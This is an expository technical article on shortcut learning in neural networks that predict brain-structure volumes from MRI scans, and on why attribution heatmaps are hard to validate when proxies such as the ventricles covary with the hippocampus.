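# Proxy features and shortcut learning in brain-scan models, and the problem of checking explanations against ground truth

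## Brain scans, prediction targets and attribution maps

Neural networks can estimate quantities such as the volume of a brain structure, a person's age or the likelihood of dementia from a brain scan. They learn from examples that do not specify which part of the image to use. A network may therefore predict a property of one structure (the target region) from a different structure that varies with it (a proxy feature). To find out what a network used, researchers compute an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each point of the scan by its contribution to the prediction.

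Suppose a network accurately predicts the volume of the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on, but its heatmap is brightest over the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain. The network may have inferred the volume from the ventricles, in which case the heatmap is right. Or it may have used the hippocampus itself, and the method that produced the heatmap put the scores in the wrong place. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* to explain that heatmaps of brain-scan models are so hard to check because the same heatmap fits both explanations.

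### The scan as data

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner produces a three-dimensional grid of numbers, one for each voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel. Siegel and colleagues took their scans from UK Biobank, a British health study that set out to scan 100,000 of its half-million volunteers. Its standard structural scan is a grid of 208 × 256 × 256 voxels, each measuring 1 × 1 × 1 mm, according to *Image processing and Quality Control for the first 10,000 brain imaging datasets* (Alfaro-Almagro, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018). That makes about 13.6 million numbers per person.

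The numbers come from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, which line up in the scanner's magnetic field. A radio pulse tips them over, and the time they take to line up again, called T1, differs between tissues. If the pulses follow each other at short intervals, this difference dominates the contrast and the image is "T1-weighted" (Burgos, 2023, *Neuroimaging in Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*). On a T1-weighted image, fluid is dark, grey matter (mostly cell bodies) is medium and white matter (mostly nerve fibres) is bright. The intensities have no fixed unit, and the same tissue can have different values on two scans, so researchers rescale the values before training.

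They also strip the skull. FMRIB's *Introduction to Brain Extraction and Registration* (2026), course slides from Oxford's brain-imaging centre, explains that scalp, marrow and other tissue outside the brain vary a great deal in contrast and shape. Registration then aligns each scan to a common template, so that each voxel position holds roughly the same anatomy in everybody. Siegel and colleagues used a linear registration to MNI152, a standard average brain, on a grid of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels. A linear registration shifts, turns, stretches and shears the whole brain at once. It cannot reshape one structure relative to its neighbours, so unusually wide ventricles stay unusually wide, and a network can still use them.

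### Hippocampus, caudate and ventricles

Each half of the brain has one lateral ventricle, a C-shaped cavity full of cerebrospinal fluid. Rushmore, Sunderland and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomically curated segmentation of human subcortical structures*, traced it and neighbouring structures by hand in 50 young adults and set out rules for every border. The caudate nucleus, a comma-shaped body of grey matter, runs along the side of the ventricle, and the ventricle's front horn forms the inner border of the caudate's head. The hippocampus is a fold of cortex under the inner part of the temporal lobe. It bulges into the inferior horn, the branch of the ventricle that reaches into that lobe. Only a thin layer of white matter separates the hippocampus from the fluid in front of it, above it and to its outer side.

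| Structure, left side | Mean volume (cm³) | Standard deviation (cm³) | Deviation ÷ mean | Overlap between two tracers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral ventricle, without inferior horn | 7.62 | 3.94 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Inferior horn | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Caudate | 4.26 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Hippocampus | 3.67 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

These figures from Rushmore and colleagues are for healthy people between 22 and 35. Even in this group, the main body of the ventricle varies about five times as much from person to person, relative to its size, as the hippocampus does. The last column gives the Dice overlap, which is 1 when two people tracing the same scan mark exactly the same voxels. It tends to be higher for large, compact shapes, so the ventricle's 0.95 is only partly a sign of sharp edges. The inferior horn, the part of the ventricle that touches the hippocampus, is small and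 often breaks up into separate pieces at the resolution of the scan.

The caudate borders the ventricle, so a network that measures the caudate properly has to find the edge between them. High heatmap scores along that edge are therefore weak evidence that the network used the ventricle as a proxy. High scores in parts of the ventricle far from the caudate would be better evidence, provided the map can be trusted.

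### The number to predict

An imaging-derived phenotype (IDP) is a number that standard software computes from a scan, such as the volume or thickness of one region. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues built the UK Biobank pipeline that produces about 4,350 IDPs per volunteer. For hippocampal volume, the software labels the voxels it classifies as hippocampus and calculates their total volume. The result is one program's measurement of the anatomy, and Rushmore and colleagues point out that automated tools are less accurate than skilled manual tracing. A network trained on these measurements also learns to reproduce the software's predictable errors.

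Siegel and colleagues trained 3D convolutional networks on such targets. A convolutional network slides small filters, which are blocks of adjustable weights, across the grid and records how strongly each location responds. Further layers do the same to these records, usually on progressively coarser grids, until the last layer outputs a single number, the predicted volume. In training, the network makes predictions for a few scans, and the training program computes the mean squared difference between predictions and IDPs, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error. In a companion manuscript, Siegel and colleagues report 150,000 such updates with eight scans each, which took about two days per network. They used scans from roughly 46,000 people, with 80% for training, 10% for validation (checks during development) and 10% for the final test.

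The error formula contains no term for location, so a prediction based on the hippocampus and an equally accurate one based on something else receive the same error.

Accuracy is usually reported as R², the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's true IDP value, ŷ is the network's prediction and ȳ is the average over everyone. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average for everyone, and negative for anything worse than that. For left hippocampal volume, Siegel and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.83 on validation scans, so the squared error was 17% of the variance and a typical error was about 0.4 standard deviations. R² was 0.89 for the left caudate and 0.91 for the left lateral ventricle.

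R² depends only on the predictions and the true values, so it can't show which voxels the model used. It does limit the simplest shortcut, since a linear rule based on one proxy can have an R² no higher than the squared correlation between the proxy and the target. Ventricle volume alone would need a correlation of about 0.91 with hippocampal volume, positive or negative, to yield an R² of 0.83. But a network could also get a good R² by combining many proxies, or by making a rough estimate from the hippocampus and refining it with the ventricles.

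### How attribution methods compute a map

All the common attribution methods start from a trained network and one scan. Here x is the scan, xᵢ is the intensity of voxel i, and f(x) is the predicted volume.

The plain gradient of voxel i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the prediction changes as that voxel becomes brighter. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, describe it as the most common way to interpret deep networks, because it is so simple. A network that measures the hippocampus correctly could well have a large gradient in a ventricle voxel next to it, because brightening that dark voxel makes fluid look more like tissue. A large gradient in a ventricle voxel therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is measuring the ventricle.

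*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviews two known weaknesses of gradients. Voxels with similar intensities can have very different gradients, which makes the map look noisy. Where the model's output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for features that brought it to that level.

Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the voxel's own intensity, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the prediction, so one can read each score as that voxel's contribution relative to an image of zeros. Siegel and colleagues object that zero is a poor point of comparison because in a brain scan it represents non-brain tissue or a scanning artefact.

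SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise in gradient maps. It makes many copies of the scan, adds different random noise to each, computes the plain gradient for every copy and averages the results. The average keeps the part of the gradient that stays stable when the image changes slightly.

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal records instead of the voxels. A convolutional layer, usually the last one, holds a number of coarse 3D maps Aₖ, one for each filter. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over all positions in map k to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the scan:

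map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Enlarging the picture smooths it but cannot restore lost detail. If the layer's grid is sixteen times coarser than a 1 mm scan, each cell is 16 mm wide, enough to include part of the hippocampus and the fluid beside it. Setting negative values to zero made sense for classifiers, where the user wants the evidence *for* a class, but when a model predicts a volume, it removes whatever lowered the estimate.

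Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. It goes back through the network layer by layer, and each unit passes its relevance on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed j. In networks with piecewise linear activations, which include most image networks, this rule gives the same map as Input × Gradient, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note. It also breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel and the denominator approaches zero. Practitioners therefore use variants, and the choice of variant changes the map. Take a unit with relevance 3 that received contributions of +4 and −1. The basic rule passes back 4 and −1. A common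 variant with the settings α = 2 and β = 1, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, passes back 6 and −3. Both pairs add up to 3, and the network is the same in both cases.

The raw scores are then processed further before anyone looks at them. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values and blurred the maps by 4 mm before evaluating them. Blurring avoids penalising a method for scores just outside the right region, but it also spreads some of the score across the border between hippocampus and ventricle. Absolute values don't show whether a voxel raised or lowered the estimate.

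Attribution methods calculate importance differently, so they can disagree. Siegel and colleagues trained one network to predict age from another type of MRI scan and compared its maps for people with multiple sclerosis against those for matched controls. LRP assigned the ventricles more importance in the patients than in the controls, while SmoothGrad assigned them less. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two results cannot both be true, which seems slightly too strong. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity to small changes while LRP divides up the output, and a voxel with an extreme intensity can receive a large share of the output even where the gradient is modest. But they are right that researchers who each used only one of the methods would have drawn opposite conclusions about the disease, and that looking at the maps does not settle which to believe.

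### Proxies, confounders, shortcuts and faithful maps

"Proxy", "confounder" and "shortcut" overlap in everyday use, but the distinctions are useful. A proxy feature is something in the image. For example, ventricle size is a proxy for hippocampal volume if the two vary together. A confounder is a variable, such as age, that affects both the target and something the network can read, which makes them correlated. As people get older, the hippocampus tends to shrink and the ventricles tend to widen, so the size of one predicts the size of the other, although neither is a measurement of the other.

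Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns a rule that works on the training data but relies on something other than what the task is meant to measure. If most of the dementia patients in a dataset were scanned on one machine and most of the healthy volunteers on another, a network could learn to tell the scanners apart. Its diagnoses might then seem accurate until it was tested on scans from a third machine. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers trained a classifier on photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf.

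Whether a proxy is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to measure the volume of the hippocampus, a network that estimates it from the ventricles is using a shortcut. Using the ventricles to estimate age may be legitimate, because they widen as part of ageing and the task isn't to measure a particular region.

An attribution map is faithful if it shows what the network used. Munroe and colleagues call this property fidelity and distinguish it from biological validity, which is agreement with what is known about the brain. If a network relies on the ventricles, a faithful map should highlight them, even if that looks wrong to an anatomist. A map can also highlight the hippocampus while the network relies on something else, an error that is easier to miss and can give false reassurance. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that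 a feature with a high importance score must contain information about the target.

In practice, researchers often conflate the two standards. Munroe and colleagues list several accepted ways of testing fidelity, including comparing a map with the image features that the model is *expected* to use, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph. That comparison tests fidelity only if the model did use the object. For a network that predicts hippocampal volume, the equivalent of the box is an outline of the hippocampus, and the open question is whether the network used the region inside it.

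## Why one brain structure can predict another

A network can infer the volume of the hippocampus from other structures only if those structures vary with it from person to person. They do, and researchers call this structural covariance. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of how brain networks develop, links this covariance to direct connections between regions, through which they support each other's growth and mature in step. Neighbouring regions also tend to covary more. *Structural covariance networks are coupled to expression of genes* compared cortical thickness across 152 regions in 296 healthy young people. The distance between two regions explained 16% of the variance in how strongly they covaried, and similar activity in a set of genes explained 9%.

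These are correlations between pairs of regions. Other influences act on the whole brain, or the whole scan, at once.

### What the regions have in common

The most obvious shared influence is head size. In *Intracranial volume*, Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues (2026) measured the space inside the skull in 35,732 UK Biobank volunteers. It averaged 1,337 cm³ in women and 1,525 cm³ in men, or 14% more. Their means and standard deviations imply that sex accounts for about 42% of the variance in head size. A bigger head usually holds a bigger hippocampus, caudate and ventricles, so head size shifts all of these volumes in the same direction.

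As people age, brain tissue shrinks and the fluid-filled ventricles grow. The skull doesn't shrink with the brain, so fluid replaces the lost tissue, both in the ventricles and in the grooves between the folds of the cortex, as *Brain Shape Changes Associated With Cerebral Atrophy* describes. The timing differs between structures. In *Subcortical volumes across the lifespan*, Dima, Modabbernia and colleagues (2021) pooled scans of 18,605 healthy people aged 3 to 90. The ventricles grew throughout life, and the caudate shrank steadily from an early peak. The volume of the hippocampus showed no significant relation to age until the sixth decade of life, after which it declined steeply.

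The strength of a proxy therefore depends on who is in the dataset. Among thirty-year-olds, age would make the size of the ventricles correlate with that of the caudate, but hardly with that of the hippocampus. The UK Biobank volunteers in Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues' sample were between 44 and 82 when scanned, a range that includes the years when the hippocampus and the ventricles both change. Late in life, much of the volume loss is also shared across the whole cortex. *Three major dimensions of human brain cortical ageing* followed people through their seventies and found that a single general factor explained 63% of the volume change across 34 cortical regions.

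Disease can speed up the same process. *Structural brain imaging in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment* reports that the hippocampus lost 1.1% of its volume in a year in healthy controls and 4.8% in people with Alzheimer's disease. In one patient, it shrank by 7.8% over two years while the ventricles grew by 16.5%. So a dataset that mixes patients with healthy people will contain a stronger link between the volumes of the two structures than a healthy sample of the same age. The caudate seems to be an exception. *Brain volumes discriminate clinical dementia rating scale categories* found that it was slightly, but not significantly, larger in people with more severe dementia.

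Scanning adds correlations that have nothing to do with anatomy. UK Biobank uses identical machines at its imaging sites, yet *Mapping brain endophenotypes associated with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis genetic risk* corrects for subtle differences between sites and for slow drift over time. Head motion is harder to correct for. *Genome-wide association studies of brain imaging phenotypes in UK Biobank* warns that it can distort every type of scan, although researchers can readily measure it only in scans that take many images in succession. Movement during a structural scan blurs edges throughout the image, so the software may misjudge the volumes of several structures in the same person.

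### What linear registration takes out

The amount by which registration stretches or shrinks a head to fit the template is itself a measure of head size, and Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues used it as one. Registration therefore does to the image roughly what dividing each volume by head size does to the numbers, and it has the same weakness. Brain structures don't all grow in proportion to the head. A common description is a power law,

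volume = α × (head size)^β

where β is 1 for a structure that grows in proportion. Suppose β were 0.7 for some structure. In a head 14% larger than another, it would be only 9.6% larger (1.14^0.7 ≈ 1.096). After registration had brought both heads to the same size, the structure would look about 4% smaller in the person with the bigger head. Other structures with a β below 1 would look smaller too, so they would still vary together.

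Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues tested how well statistical methods correct for head size when comparing men's and women's brains. They judged each method against results from 5,647 men and 5,647 women matched for age and head size. Including head size as a variable in the regression worked best, but small effects remained in some regions with every method.

Registration leaves most of the other shared influences in place: changes in proportion from ageing and disease, differences in contrast between scanners, and motion blur.

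FreeSurfer, the software that produced Siegel and colleagues' target volumes, measures structures at their original size, but the networks received registered scans, which do not preserve that size. Even a network that traced the hippocampus perfectly in such a scan would obtain only its size relative to the head, while the target is in cubic millimetres. To predict the target, the network also has to find signs of the original head size, many of which probably lie outside the hippocampus. Networks do seem to find them, as Siegel and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 for the raw volume of the brain stem.

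### How strong the measured links are

Some researchers deliberately use the ventricles as a proxy. Chen, Doering and colleagues (2025), in *Lateral Ventricle Volumes Predict Hippocampal Volume and Cognition*, note that the hippocampus is small and hard to measure, while the lateral ventricles are easy to outline even on low-resolution scans. A network may come to rely on the ventricles for similar reasons. In 518 participants in studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, larger ventricles predicted a smaller hippocampus, and faster ventricle enlargement predicted faster hippocampal shrinkage. Chen and colleagues corrected both volumes for head size, so differences in head size don't explain the relationship. They report a slope of −0.04, which would mean about 40 mm³ less hippocampus for each extra cubic centimetre of ventricle if both volumes are in the same unit. R², which measures how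 closely individual people follow the line, can't be calculated from the slope alone.

Alliey-Rodriguez, Grey and colleagues (2019), in *NRXN1 is associated with enlargement of the temporal horns*, studied 777 people with an average age of 37, of whom 483 had a psychotic disorder. They measured the temporal horn, also called the inferior horn of the ventricle. After adjustment for head size, age and sex, its volume had a correlation of −0.15 with hippocampal volume and +0.10 with caudate volume. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the horn accounted for only about 2% of the variance in hippocampal volume left after adjustment (0.15² ≈ 0.023).

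One volume may be a more useful shortcut for predicting the other than this result suggests, because the adjustment had removed three of the main reasons for the two to vary together, and most of the participants were too young for much age-related shrinkage. A network trained on UK Biobank learns from scans of older people in which the effects of age and sex are still present.

*Ventricular and Choroid Plexus Morphological Alterations* reports a correlation of −0.29 between the left ventricle and total cortical volume, and −0.47 between the right ventricle and the right cortex. Both figures come from a few dozen patients with frontotemporal dementia, so they are imprecise and probably stronger than in the general population.

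The best large-scale evidence covers only grey matter. *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data* (Fürtjes, Arathimos and colleagues, 2023) reports a principal component analysis of 83 grey-matter volumes in 36,778 UK Biobank participants. This method first finds the weighted sum of the volumes that captures as much of their variation as possible. This first component accounted for 31% of the variance, so a typical region has a correlation of about 0.56 with it (the square root of 0.31).

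*Shaping brain structure* compared the thickness of 400 patches of cortex after removing the variation they share, by controlling for age, sex and each person's average thickness. The average correlation was 0.05 between patches in the same brain network and −0.01 between patches in different ones. These correlations are low partly because subtracting a person's average forces the remaining differences to cancel out.

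### A model with one shared factor

A small model shows how accurate a network could become without using the target region. Let H be hippocampal volume, V ventricular volume, and G a shared factor, something like general preservation of brain tissue. All three have mean 0 and variance 1.

H = 0.7G + h

V = −0.8G + v

Here h and v are the local parts, which are independent of G and of each other. When G is high, the hippocampus tends to be large and the ventricles small. G contributes 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance of H, which leaves 0.51 for h. The same calculation gives v a variance of 0.36.

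The local parts have nothing in common, so the correlation between H and V comes entirely from G and equals 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.56. The best prediction of H from V is −0.56V, and its accuracy is

R² = (0.7 × 0.8)² ≈ 0.31

A network could do better by using more structures. Each one is another noisy reading of G, and when the network combines them, their local parts tend to average out. With k proxies that all depend on G as strongly as the ventricles do, the accuracy is

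R² = 0.49 × 0.64k / (0.64k + 0.36)

This gives 0.38 for two proxies, 0.44 for five and 0.46 for ten. It never goes above 0.49, however many proxies there are and however the network combines them, because information about h is found only in the hippocampus itself, and even perfect knowledge of G provides none.

So in this model, a network could reach an R² of 0.45, which many people would call a success, even if the hippocampus were missing from every scan.

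An R² above 0.49 would show that the network had used some information from the hippocampus. Siegel and colleagues' network for raw hippocampal volume reached 0.83. If the model were accurate, at least 0.34 of that would have to come from h, which is two thirds of the local variance. The other 0.49 could come from the hippocampus, the ventricles or both. High accuracy can therefore rule out a network that relies only on proxies, but not one that relies on them heavily.

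The values 0.7 and 0.8 are illustrative, and the real ceiling could be higher or lower. Replacing 0.7 with Fürtjes and colleagues' typical value of 0.56 would give a ceiling of 0.31. But several things raise it. For example, the left and right hippocampus resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the brain, so a network could learn part of the left one's "local" variation from the right one.

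Brain structures also share more than one factor. Fjell, Grydeland and colleagues (2021), in *The genetic organization of longitudinal subcortical volumetric change*, grouped structures by how their volumes changed together in children and adolescents, and found five groups. The ventricles formed one group and the caudate was alone in another, while the hippocampus was grouped with the thalamus, brain stem, cerebellum and white matter. The pattern in adults was similar, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of results.

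With two factors, a weak correlation between two structures is less reassuring than it seems. Let S stand for head size and A for ageing, independent of each other, and suppose that

H = 0.5S − 0.5A + h

V = 0.5S + 0.5A + v

The correlation between the hippocampus (H) and the ventricles (V) is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the ventricles alone do not help predict the hippocampus. But a network that could estimate S and A from many structures would reach an R² of 0.5. Checking the proxies one at a time would miss this.

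Researchers have to measure the ceiling for a real target, for example by blanking out the region and retraining. Without that measurement, a middling R² is hard to interpret. Siegel and colleagues' networks predicted the thickness of two folds of the cortex, with an R² of 0.52 for the short insular gyrus and 0.56 for the postcentral gyrus. Neither is far above the 0.49 of the one-factor model.

### How widely raw targets correlate with the scan

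Siegel and colleagues also looked for these shared influences directly in the images. They took 5,000 registered scans, halved the resolution and blurred them slightly. For each voxel, they tested whether brightness correlated with a given IDP across people, without adjusting for age, sex or head size. They then counted how many of the significantly correlated voxels lay inside a mask of the target region.

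| Raw target | Significant voxels inside the target's mask | R² of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Area of gyrus rectus, left | 6% | 0.66 |
| Thickness of short insular gyrus, left | 7% | 0.52 |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus, right | 8% | 0.56 |
| Volume of brain stem | 10% | 0.99 |
| Volume of hippocampus, left | 11% | 0.83 |
| Area of orbital gyrus, left | 13% | 0.81 |
| Volume of caudate, left | 14% | 0.89 |
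| Intensity of pallidum, right | 15% | 0.62 |
| Intensity of putamen, left | 16% | 0.77 |
| Volume of lateral ventricle, left | 42% | 0.91 |

For the hippocampus, about eight significant voxels lay outside the mask for every one inside it. The ratio was about sixteen to one for the gyrus rectus, a narrow strip on the underside of the frontal lobe. All of these correlations remained after linear registration, so Siegel and colleagues then removed the shared variation from the targets.

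A large region tends to have a higher percentage because it contains more voxels, which probably explains part of the ventricle's 42%. The width of the masks is also unclear. Siegel and colleagues enlarged each mask to include the region's borders, by 20 mm according to the main text of their companion manuscript and by 2 mm according to its appendix. With a 2 mm margin, a hippocampus mask would have a volume of roughly 10 cm³. If it contained 11% of the significant voxels, all the significant voxels together could fill at most about 90 cm³, well under a tenth of the brain. With a 20 mm margin, the mask would exceed 100 cm³ and the significant voxels could cover most of the brain. The 20 mm margin fits better with their description of the uncorrected correlations for the pallidum as widespread across the brain. But a mask that wide would also include the neighbouring part of the ventricle,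 so a voxel inside the target's mask could still belong to a proxy.

With 5,000 scans, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. A correlation of around 0.07 would probably remain significant after correction for the number of voxels tested, but a voxel with that correlation accounts for only half a percent of the variance in the target. A network can combine thousands of these voxels, though many will carry the same information, so the number of significant voxels doesn't determine R².

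## When a network learns the proxy instead of the target

A correlation between the hippocampus and the rest of the brain lets a network use a proxy but doesn't force it to. Which structures it uses depends on how well each one predicts the target and how easily the network can extract it from the image.

Geirhos and colleagues gave a general account of the problem in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020). *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects that account with experiments that Shah and colleagues also published in 2020. In one of these, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes, each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck. The digit and the photograph each predicted the class perfectly and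 differed only in difficulty.

Every network that Shah and colleagues trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. Larger networks, ensembles and training on deliberately disturbed images made no difference. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the simpler feature simplicity bias. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shah and colleagues also found that it can reduce accuracy on new data, even when the simpler feature is the less predictive one.

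*From the Loss Landscape* revisits the same task, ranks the features inside trained networks by importance, and reports that networks generally do pick up the photographs. Both results could be right if the networks encode the photograph but hardly use it to produce the answer. If so, finding hippocampal volume encoded in a network would not show that the prediction depends on it.

### Predictivity and availability

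Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied two properties of a feature separately. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Their artificial examples each had a label of +1 or −1, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. They spread the two features over 100 input numbers:

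x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and α sets how strongly a feature shows up in the input. A large α represents a feature that is repeated across many pixels or varies widely in brightness.

The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it no more often than that. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would have relied somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53. Shortcut bias grew with network depth, and linear networks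 had little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived which feature has more influence in two-layer networks. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's availability and μ is the distance between a class's average and zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and one of 85% to 1.04, so by this rule the less predictive feature would have more influence once it was 1.24 times as available. The rule rests on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it could be very small.

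### A large, high-contrast proxy and a small, folded target

Hermann and colleagues then tested availability in images. They drew a circle and a square on each image and used the colour of each shape to encode one of the features. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Siegel and colleagues used a 3D version of the same architecture in their companion manuscript.

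In a brain scan, the relevant information is a structure's size, so the number of voxels that change from person to person matters more than the number the structure occupies. In the young adults Rushmore and colleagues studied, the standard deviation in volume was 3.94 cm³ for the main body of the left ventricle and 0.38 cm³ for the left hippocampus. On a 1 mm grid, that is about 3,900 voxels and 380 voxels. If every voxel changed by the same amount, the ventricle's α would be about 3.2 times the hippocampus's (the square root of ten). Contrast could raise the ratio further, since fluid is dark and the white matter around much of the ventricle is bright. A ratio of 3.2 is well above the 1.24 in the example, but the ventricles may predict the hippocampus much less well than an 85% feature predicts its label. The rule was also derived for two-layer networks and may not hold for a convolutional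 network that detects small local patterns.

Folding and indistinct borders make a target harder to extract in another way. Suppose a small network has two inputs that determine the class equally well. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is either +1 or −1 for one class and 0 for the other. Shah and colleagues proved that the network comes to rely on the first input, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the gradients. Every training example pushes the first input's weight in the same direction, so that weight grows steadily. Examples push the second input's weight in opposite directions, so that weight fluctuates.

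More dark voxels in the middle of the brain nearly always mean larger ventricles, so brightness there is a fairly consistent guide to ventricle size. Brightness is a less consistent guide to hippocampal volume, because a voxel near the edge of the hippocampus may hold grey matter, white matter or fluid, depending on how that person's hippocampus is folded and placed. The network has to identify the shape before it can estimate the volume.

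### When using the proxy is statistically justified

A network that reads the target imperfectly has good reason to use a proxy as well. Suppose that it obtains a noisy reading M = H + e of the hippocampal volume H, where e is random error. Take the ventricle volume V to have a correlation of −0.56 with H, as in the one-factor model. The best linear prediction then has the following weights:

| Variance of the reading error | Weight on M | Weight on V | R² with both | R² with M alone |
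|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | −0.15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The less accurately a network can measure the hippocampus, the more the best prediction depends on the ventricles. Coarse images, motion blur, too few training scans and anything else that makes the hippocampus harder to measure therefore increase the use of proxies, even without any simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues count reliance on a proxy as bias only when it exceeds what the best prediction requires. This distinction doesn't affect whether a heatmap over the ventricles is right, because the network used them in both cases.

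### The shared variation comes first

Training also fits some patterns in the data earlier than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how adjusting the weights for one training example changes the predictions for the others. Its eigenvectors are separate patterns across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue λ. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the part of the error that lies along pattern i shrinks as

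errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Suppose that one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. When the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the other is still at 63%.

In a linear model, images vary most along the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In brain scans, these patterns probably include the effects of ageing, which changes the ventricles, the grooves of the cortex and many other voxels together. If training stops early, a network may therefore have learned much of this shared variation but little that is specific to the hippocampus.

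Longer training doesn't necessarily even this out. Lim and colleagues consider data that form clusters whose centres lie in directions at right angles to each other. In a fully trained linear network, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is

wₖ = πₖmₖ / (σ² + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the examples, mₖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The imbalance persists only if the examples within a cluster differ a lot from each other, and brains of the same age and sex certainly do.

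Lim and colleagues checked the pattern in small networks trained on images. In one dataset, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the digits in one class and 5% in the other. The features with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the patch, and in photographs of birds they responded mainly to the background. They also showed that the shortcut can still dominate after a correction that limits how far apart the network pushes its outputs. But all these tasks involved classification with a majority group, while the volume of a brain structure is a continuous target. The result about speed therefore applies more directly to brain scans than the result about final weights does.

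### A proxy nearly as predictive as the target

Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds. They kept the bird 99% predictive and gradually made the background more predictive. The networks became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate on images where they conflicted, and the gap grew faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on the conflicting images.

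Müller and Berens (2026) found in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that a network's reliance on shortcuts in medical images also depends on how strongly the confounder correlates with the disease in the training data. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in about 100,000 chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Their best models came from showing the network rare combinations of disease and confounder more often and training it to keep information about the two separate. For hippocampal volume, the rare combinations would be ventricles and a hippocampus that are both unusually large or both unusually small.

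### Few training scans

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the number of examples and the strength of the proxy interact. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data:

total length = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. A simple proxy rule has a low L and a high D. A more complex but more accurate rule becomes the better choice once

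N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

In one experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the task was to decide whether a digit was below 5. The shape always gave the right answer, and the colour gave it 75% of the time. A rule that uses only the colour then needs 0.81 extra bits per image to encode the answers. A more accurate proxy takes more data to displace. If the colour were right 90% of the time, the rule would need only 0.47 extra bits, and it would take about 1.7 times as many images for the shape to become worth learning.

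The networks did rely on colour when they had few images, and shifted gradually to shape as the number grew. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, although the networks were small, had no convolutional layers and used images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

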